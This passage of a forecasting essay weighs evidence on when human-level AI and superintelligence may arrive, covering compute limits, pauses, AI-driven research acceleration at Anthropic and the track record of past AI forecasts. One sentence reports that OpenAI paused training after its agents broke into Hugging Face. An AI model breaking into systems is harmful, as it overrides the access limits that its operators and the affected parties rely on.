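In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue for something close to the last row. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of computing power for experiments, so halving that growth rate halves progress. When they add human researchers as a second input, progress falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

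They apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than it otherwise would. But they started from the old seven-month doubling time, and the projections predate the jump in revenue in 2026.

Strict proportionality also fits recent history poorly. METR's doubling time shortened without a matching acceleration in training computing power, so software progress must have sped up for other reasons. But some software gains depend on scale. In one set of experiments described by Epoch AI, the design behind modern language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The most likely result is therefore between the second and third rows, a delay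 of one to two years for the earlier threshold.

A slowdown in chips would delay later thresholds more than earlier ones, so it would affect forecasts of superintelligence in the 2030s more than Bengio's. Based on the chip and money figures, the slowdown also seems likely to start around 2029, when much of his five years will have passed.

### If developers slow down on purpose

Governments or companies could also decide to hold AI back while chips and money are still plentiful. Many forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, including those of Lifland and colleagues and of Christiano, assume that they won't. If, for example, human-level AI is 60% likely by 2030 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance of human-level AI by then is 48%.

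That second probability should probably have risen in 2026. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, which calls for an international effort to create ways to manage the speed of AI development. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis also want the world to be able to coordinate a pause. The ability to pause doesn't mean a pause will happen, so these statements alone don't yet justify changing any forecast date.

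A pause might also delay AI by less than the length of the pause. If companies stopped training and research for a year but kept adding chips at the usual rate, they could restart with a much larger training run. They would have lost only the year's software progress, a delay of five to seven months on the figures above. The delay would be closer to a full year if investors stopped paying for chips that the companies couldn't use.

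A pause by American companies alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In October, the best model that anyone can download, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's measure of cybersecurity skill. But US export rules restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. Chinese developers might therefore catch up with a paused American model fairly soon but take much longer to surpass it. The export rules hardly affect when American companies might reach human-level AI, but they would lengthen the delay caused by an American pause.

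## Whether AI will speed up its own development

Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028, such as Christiano's, depend on AI speeding up its own development, while Bengio's October forecast does not. Around the middle of 2027, AI would have an even chance of finishing a month-long software task if progress continued at its recent pace. Progress would then have to become several times faster for AI to outperform the best people in every field within another year or so. Forecasters who expect such a speedup mostly expect it to come from AI doing AI research.

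### When the loop grows and when it fades

AI could speed up its own development through a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better AI research, which produces better AI. Most recent work focuses on a loop that runs through software alone, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines that version. Its 22 authors include Bengio, Hinton, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, and its authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

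They first estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That gives 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ only thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic.

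So many extra researchers would surely make progress faster at first. Whether it would then keep getting faster depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* doubles the amount of research a fixed stock of chips can do. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, *r*. Each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

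Estimates of *r* from the history of three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes two weeks, and after about 17 months AI progresses ten times as fast as at the start.

The uncertainty is much wider than the range of 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a loop that fades. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains.

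A likely reason is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates credit researchers with some of the progress that came from computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. If computing power produced 45% of the progress credited to researchers, for example, λ would fall to 0.77 and *r* to 0.76, and each doubling would take 18% longer than the last. Most of the estimates also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements made after the first stage of training.

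### Experiments, training time and human work

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. A small experiment may reveal little about a huge model, but researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs and could get better at it.

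The time each cycle of the loop takes is a separate limit on growth. If continued indefinitely, the calculation above makes *A* infinite after about 19 months, so the formula must fail before then. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero. If the cycle time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but *A* remains finite at every date.

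Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the calculation the third doubling already takes less than that. If every doubling took at least three months, progress would reach at most 1.5 times its starting speed, instead of ten times. That limit is too pessimistic, because one training run might bring several doublings, and developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Still, the tenfold figure depends heavily on the length of the training cycle, which nobody has yet shown can be shortened.

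The need for human work could also limit the speed-up. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, AI can't make the whole process more than ten times faster, even if it does the rest instantly. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, so needing people for a few tasks wouldn't make AI-driven AI development harmless. Human work would limit the speed-up more if AI companies wanted people to approve each step for safety.

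### How much AI research AI already does

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A more useful figure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of several measures.

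If AI completely took over 26 per cent of the work at Anthropic and people did everything else at their old speed, the company would get only about 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure should be higher because AI also helps people with the rest, unless much of what AI does is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The two published endpoints also fit very different projections. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-curve reaches 90% in January 2027. Both projections would be wrong if the remaining work is harder than the work AI took over first, which seems likely. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

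Their own extrapolation uses METR's time horizons instead. If the horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024, AI will complete projects that take people several months by mid-2028. METR's figures roughly support this even at 80% reliability, where Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 would grow to about 1,260 hours, or seven and a half working months, by June 2028.

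Chan and colleagues call the extrapolation tentative and the evidence for an explosion preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They think AI does not yet help enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, though newer systems are probably getting close. The paper gives no date for superintelligence, so having his name on it commits Bengio to the view that governments should prepare for an explosion now, but not to the 2027 forecasts.

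### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should be visible in how fast a company's models improve. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The figures below are from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

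| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before, if a point represents as much progress at the top of the index as lower down.

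METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast and 1.4 the better estimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including them hides some of the real acceleration. In that case 1.9 would be the better estimate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

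Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but this is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but that much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The assessment therefore provides little evidence about whether judgement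 is also improving faster.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's private case may be stronger than its public one, as Mowshowitz infers, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though METR has a good record and no obvious reason to exaggerate.

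Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

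### From METR's figure to a superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. They first worked out how much of the acceleration is due to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, the gain is 0.9. If AI causes 80% of that gain, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 times as fast, or about 1.7. Applying the 80% to the logarithm of the speedup instead (1.9 to the power 0.8) also gives about 1.7. The result depends much more on the starting figure than on the method, since METR's 1.4 for all developers would give only 1.3.

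The result surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress that much by November. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
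| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

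Five of the six methods give 2027, but they are far from independent. Several depend on Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, and Davidson's model assumes the disputed feedback loop. The straight-line projection for research taste is the most impressive because it gives 2027 without any further acceleration. But it requires a good measurement of AI's research taste today, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The full model in the last row gives an earlier date partly because it usually starts from a higher level of taste. In the median case, that level already matched a median researcher's in September.

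The model generates thousands of possible histories with different assumptions, and the forecasters filter out those that don't fit what has happened. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining histories gave a later SAR date than February's because growth in them was slower.

Filtering treats the measurement as correct, which is a weakness. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance to a real speed-up of 1.7 or more, and METR's method would produce a figure that high 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After such a measurement, the chance that the speed-up is real would still be only 20%. A surprising measurement should reduce confidence in the model as well as make its fast histories more likely, and Lifland and colleagues do spend part of their post explaining why the model was wrong. Doubt about the model also applies to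 the February 2027 date, which comes from its most extreme histories.

Their overall forecasts are less precise than the figures in the table. They all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling could contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

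Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may not hold. Stan reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Lifland and colleagues themselves want the whole industry to pause.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. By 22 November he had changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives his reasons, three of which concern METR's 80% figure.

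The first cause he suspects is the computing power used for experiments. Besides the final training run, companies use chips to test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models they never release, as Denain and Wu describe. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments.

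He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In the model, doubling Anthropic's computing power for experiments relative to its usual trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks something like this almost certainly happened. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so it makes sense for a company to give them more chips.

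Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to make a new estimate. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the company also gives them *K* times the chips, progress becomes *K* times as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the speed-up and chips for 45%. METR's 80% would then divide into 44% for AI and 36% for chips. Using 44% in Lifland and colleagues' calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of 1.4 instead of 1.7.

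The argument is good, but Tadepalli's estimate of 45% is probably too high. It assumes that Anthropic could get more research chips about as cheaply as before, but chips have become scarce and expensive. Public accounts don't show whether the company's spending on experiments grew faster than it used to, as the estimate requires. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives only the growth of the total.

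The distinction may not matter much over the next year, because Anthropic can keep adding chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) also describes a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. But a software-only explosion requires research to advance much faster than the supply of chips grows. The more of the recent gain came from extra chips, the weaker the evidence that this can happen.

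Tadepalli's second objection is to the speed-ups that staff report. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12-fold. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had used a sevenfold speed-up in his explainer, which produced an overall speed-up due to AI of only about 1.6-fold.

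Tadepalli now thinks a sevenfold speedup is absurd. In the model, making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. If that were right, Anthropic should rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models. He suspects that few people at the company would agree to either.

OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ √0.6 for headcount). In the model, this makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

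The OpenAI answers are better evidence than the polls, because it is easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say you would give up colleagues. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted even a fourfold speed-up, defined as AI being as useful as having technical staff work four hours for every hour they actually work.

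But 1.3 is too low as a measure of AI's whole contribution, because the question compared current AI with GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that could already write a lot of code, rather than with no AI. METR's comparison period ended two months before GPT-5.2 came out, so the answers also leave out some of the improvement METR was measuring, and they come from another company. They are strong evidence against figures of 7 or 12, but hardly any evidence against a figure such as 2.

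Reaching 1.6 required a sevenfold speed-up, so anyone who rejects that speed-up has to give up part of the 80%, or Greenblatt's model, or the estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled. Chips for experiments seem the most natural way to fill the gap. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The third objection is that Google DeepMind caught up. Tadepalli argues that if AI's help were decisive, the company with the best AI should have increased its lead. Six months earlier, he had thought that only OpenAI and Anthropic were in the race, because their better internal models would keep them ahead. Google's Gemini 4 models then did very well on benchmarks, although Google's figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

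This is the weakest of the three. Google also uses AI in its research and has more chips than almost anyone, so it could catch up even if AI's help mattered a great deal. Tadepalli concedes that a gap in internal models probably remains. Earlier in the month, Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stressed that the acceleration shows up only if you count models the public can't use. Google's return is still evidence against the idea that a small lead in automated research already puts a company out of reach.

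Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project seems to have answered Tadepalli directly by early December. On the public evidence, an AI speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.5 times looks more likely than 1.7, though METR has seen evidence that might justify the higher figure. Even a speed-up of 1.3 times would be new. If it stayed constant, it would shorten a wait of four years at the old pace to about three. It would have to grow quickly to produce superintelligence in 2027.

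### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's remaining objection would hold even if METR's figures were right. The assessment is about AI speeding up AI research, whereas TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Many people with long timelines accept that AI could automate AI research. They doubt that this would then lead to TED-AI, and nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds.

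Lifland and colleagues' forecast depends heavily on the step from SAR to TED-AI being short. Suppose SAR has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI has a 50% chance, the middle of their range. Then in two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrives by that date, TED-AI must arrive by then too, often within a few months of SAR. Tadepalli writes that in their model TED-AI is just another milestone of AI research. Someone who expected the step to take three years could accept their whole argument about SAR and still give TED-AI almost no chance of arriving before 2028.

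The main reason to expect a delay is the difficulty of getting data. An agent doing AI research can test its changes quickly, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. For example, a SAR could design a better way to learn from teachers' decisions in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait until the end of the school year to find out whether those decisions worked.

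The best argument for a short step is that people learn a profession from far less data than models use. A trainee lawyer becomes competent after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model has read. If a SAR found a way for models to learn as efficiently as people do, existing records, textbooks and conversations might be enough for most desk jobs. Millions of automated researchers would have a good chance of finding such a method if it exists and they can test it on a computer. Nobody has shown that either condition holds. Human researchers have worked for years on giving models lasting memory, and today's models still lack it, which suggests that the problem is not easy.

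The rising scores on freelance projects are some evidence that progress spreads beyond checkable work. But good human examples to train on are scarce for work at the level of top experts, and even scarcer for work beyond that level.

Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as a forecast of superintelligence, but an AI that equals the best experts would still have to surpass them. The AI's speed and number of copies could make that step quick, but the usual equations for AI speeding up its own development don't help estimate how long it would take. Ord points out that these equations measure how much labour a given stock of chips can supply, so they really describe a "labour explosion". Chan and colleagues make the related point that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

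## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many earlier forecasts about AI can already be checked, though a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 can't be checked for another year. Some of the earlier ones came from people and groups whose current timelines get the most attention, including Hinton, Amodei and the AI Futures Project.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

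Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If you believe the chance is *p* but announce *q*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Announcing 100% instead raises it to 0.30.

"Within a few years" can't be scored because it has no deadline, agreed test or probability. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to turn old predictions into checkable ones. Some were already checkable, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. But the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and readers had to study his paper to find out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala also warn against making a prediction stronger or weaker in the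 process, which is tempting for anyone who already likes or dislikes the forecaster.

### Forecasts that came too early

Armstrong said in a talk that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and gave AI its name more or less expected to reach AGI, or something near it, with a few months' work. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite mistake, claiming that AI had nearly reached its limits.

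Also in 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the Dartmouth participants and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon gave no probability, but if he meant 90%, his Brier score would be 0.81. "Any work" is a much harder standard to meet than Bengio's, but the forecast would have failed by Bengio's standard too, because the computers of 1985 couldn't do most mental tasks better than most people.

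Hinton's best-known miss is more recent. At a Toronto conference in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was “completely obvious” that deep learning would do better within five years. The New Republic also quotes him hedging that “It might be 10 years”, which would have been 2026. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% since 2016 and that hospitals still can't find enough of them. A recruiting site counted 7,469 open posts in May, and the average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

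Gans's *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* separates Hinton's advice from his prediction, and these figures count more clearly against the advice. Software could overtake radiologists at reading scans without putting them out of work, because they also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Demand has grown too, with caseloads up 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

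Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. So the forecast failed even on his narrower reading. Bengio and Sutton were on stage with him in 2016, and Gans recalls no objection from either. This suggests that the forecast sounded reasonable to people who knew the field, though it doesn't show that they agreed with it.

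Radiology also shows why job figures would be a poor test of Bengio's claim in 2030. AI could beat most people at most mental tasks while employment in occupations that involve those tasks kept rising.

Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, lists that one as missed. Musk has since predicted that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

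By August the site had settled five of its 12 forecasts. Only one was right, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Besides Musk's and Hinton's, the misses were Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The site deliberately picks the "loudest" forecasts, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how AI forecasts do in general. Amodei also seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026, though you would expect that to happen at Anthropic earlier than at most places.

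### Always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made between the 1950s and 2012, and reduced each to a single median date. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. They found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

Armstrong and Sotala's most-quoted finding, that experts' predictions look no different from anyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible answers. Several people, including Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were therefore counted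 as both experts and non-experts. Both authors accept the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures using correct groups.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI make forecasts much like those of futurists, while other AI researchers are more cautious. The preference for a date 10 to 25 years off remains after the correction in every group but the last, though the data are sparse and the table doesn't show that any group was accurate. If people say "20 years" in 1965 and again in 1995, their answers mostly reflect what sounds sensible and depend little on the state of the research.

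Published predictions also give a skewed picture of what researchers believed, because bold ones are more likely to get into print. Most respondents to Michie's 1972 survey were far more cautious, but the database seems to count the whole survey as a single entry.

### Forecasts that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Four of its AI questions now have answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

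| Outcome | Experts | Score | Superforecasters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU result | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| **Mean of the three** | | **0.50** | | **0.77** |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| **Mean of all four** | | **0.58** | | **0.82** |

Both groups did much worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

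The four misses overlap as evidence, because language models improving faster than expected could produce all of them. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With a shared cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, so the forecasts were still badly wrong, but the error is closer to one mistake than to four.

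Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster who departs from an AI trend needs a good reason.

Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys made a similar mistake. In 2016 Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that the panel had expected six milestones too early and six too late, which is a very good result. The 2022 panel did far worse, with nine milestones arriving before its dates and none after. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five milestones that the panel had put between four and ten years away. The panel even gave future dates for things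 AI had already done, such as beating top poker players, which happened in 2019.

The earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023. The count of nine early and none late is therefore weaker evidence against the panel than it seems. However, eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% range, which counts heavily against it.

Alexander suspects that researchers habitually say moderately hard things are five to ten years away, whatever year they are asked. The median shift in forecast dates between the two surveys was three years, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had kept their dates fixed and the six expected if they had kept the number of years away fixed. The habit did no harm in 2016, but it made forecasts too late in 2022, when many of the moderately hard things were only months away.

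The 2016 panel's record no longer looks good either, because its forecast for mathematics was decades too late. The panel expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected this in 2037, but AI was doing it in 2026.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody can check those dates yet, but the revisions show that forecasters kept being surprised in the same direction, which shouldn't happen often to people who have already taken the available evidence into account.

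Forecasts for 2026 looked too low within weeks. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By 5 March, her guess was more than 100 hours. She had finished third out of 421 people in a forecasting survey for 2025. Her January forecast may never be scored properly, because METR can't measure horizons reliably above 16 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that several models in a row beat expectations.

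On 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute told LEAP's panellists that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and asked what it would be at the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to both medians.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's average since 2019. The experts had in effect extended this long-run trend. Using the 4.3-month doubling time that METR had published in January would have given 5.8 hours.

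### How AI 2027's dates moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the most-discussed forecast of recent years, is a story that describes month by month how AI might develop at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Bengio recommended reading it, while noting that nobody can know the future.

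People took Kokotajlo seriously partly because of a similar forecast from August 2021, in which he predicted large training runs, export controls on chips and models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says someone who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years since.

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely year, not their median. The two can differ widely when a forecast has a long tail. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 5% to 2030 and the rest to later years has a most likely year of 2027 and a median at the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of the project's two main forecasters. The dates below are for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). The early rows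 instead give dates for AGI, which was defined more loosely.

| When they gave it | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the January dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts the earlier date of 2027 for AI that can code on its own with a new one in the early 2030s, and gives 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, and mistook Lifland's settings in its public model for Kokotajlo's view. The objection is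 fair, but in nine months Kokotajlo's median did move later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both men's TED-AI medians earlier again, by about a year and a half, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the two men had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues returned their forecast to 2027.

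Their renewed forecast is bolder than the original. In April 2025, neither man's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By November 2026, the authors' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and the group publishes its revisions, which few others do. But in about a year and a half, Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later and then most of the way back. The November dates will probably move by a couple of years too, in either direction.

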